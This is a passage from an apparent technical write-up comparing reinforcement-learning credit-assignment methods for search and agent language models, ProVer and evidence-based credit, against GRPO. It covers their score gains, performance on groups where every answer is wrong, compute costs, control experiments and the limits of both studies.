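The gain over GRPO is 1.03 points with the 3B model and 4.80 with the 7B model. The 7B figure probably overstates the benefit, because GRPO did unusually badly at that size. It scored only 0.63 points higher than with the 3B model, while RLOO, which differs mainly in how it scales the advantages, gained more than 5. The lead over GiGPO, the best of the other methods at 7B, is 1.53 points. The average also gives equal weight to each test set, including one with only 125 questions, where ten more correct answers account for 1.14 of the 4.80 points.

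One aim of the method was to learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. These made up about 40% of the 3B model's training groups, and the method produced nonzero credit in 97.8% of them. But nonzero credit wasn't enough to improve the policy. An otherwise similar version that credited only the query, not the reasoning before it, produced nonzero credit in 98.0% of such groups but scored 35.27, below GRPO. Giving the first search's credit to every token also scored below GRPO, at 36.42.

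At 3B, evidence-based credit also reduced the share of episodes with a duplicate query, from 42.4% under GRPO to 24.8%. But at 7B the share was higher with evidence-based credit (8.4%) than under GRPO (0.7%), so fewer repeated searches can't explain the larger gain at 7B.

The score can miss useful documents. Suppose a question asks where the country with a certain code lies. A document that names the country may not make the correct answer more likely until a second search finds a page about that country. Because $U_k$ includes later gains, the first search still gets credit if the agent runs the second, but not if it stops after the first.

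### Costs and controls

Both methods use extra evidence to refine GRPO's credit, but they have different requirements:

| | ProVer | Evidence-based credit |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Change in the policy's chance of success | Change in the likelihood of a reference answer |
| What it requires | States that software can restore, and a judge | Reference answers and retrieved documents |
| Groups in which every rollout fails | No extra signal | Usually some signal |
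| Main extra cost | 16 continuations for each segment it tests | Scoring the reference answer with each new set of documents |
| Most useful control | The same number of rollouts without the judge | The same training loss without the extra credit |
| Lead over the best other method in the study | 3.9 and 2.1 points | 1.0 and 1.5 points |

With the 4B model, ProVer generated 2.4% more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld, 11.6% more on WebShop and 16.8% more on SearchQA. Running time can increase by a larger percentage than the token count, because the software must also wait for the judge and restore the environment. On SearchQA, a training step took 2.25 minutes with ProVer and 1.39 minutes with GRPO. The judge cost only a few cents per step on SearchQA and ALFWorld.

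ProVer's estimate is closer to what the policy gradient needs, so it's the better choice when software can restore the environment with little computation and the policy already succeeds sometimes. Evidence-based credit suits question answering, where reference answers are available and scoring one takes much less computation than completing a task. For agents that write software, developers would need to replace the document score, perhaps with a measure based on test results or error messages. Wang and colleagues leave this to future work.

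Neither study tested the very long tasks that make credit assignment hardest. GRPO's rollouts averaged about 1,850 generated tokens on ALFWorld and about 290 on SearchQA. Agents in the evidence-based study could take at most four actions. The policies in both studies had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the other training results in this area come from models of similar size. A larger model might make better use of the documents it finds, so its good searches would lose less credit because of bad answers. But it would probably also be used on longer tasks, where each continuation takes more compute and a judge must find the decisive turn among many more.
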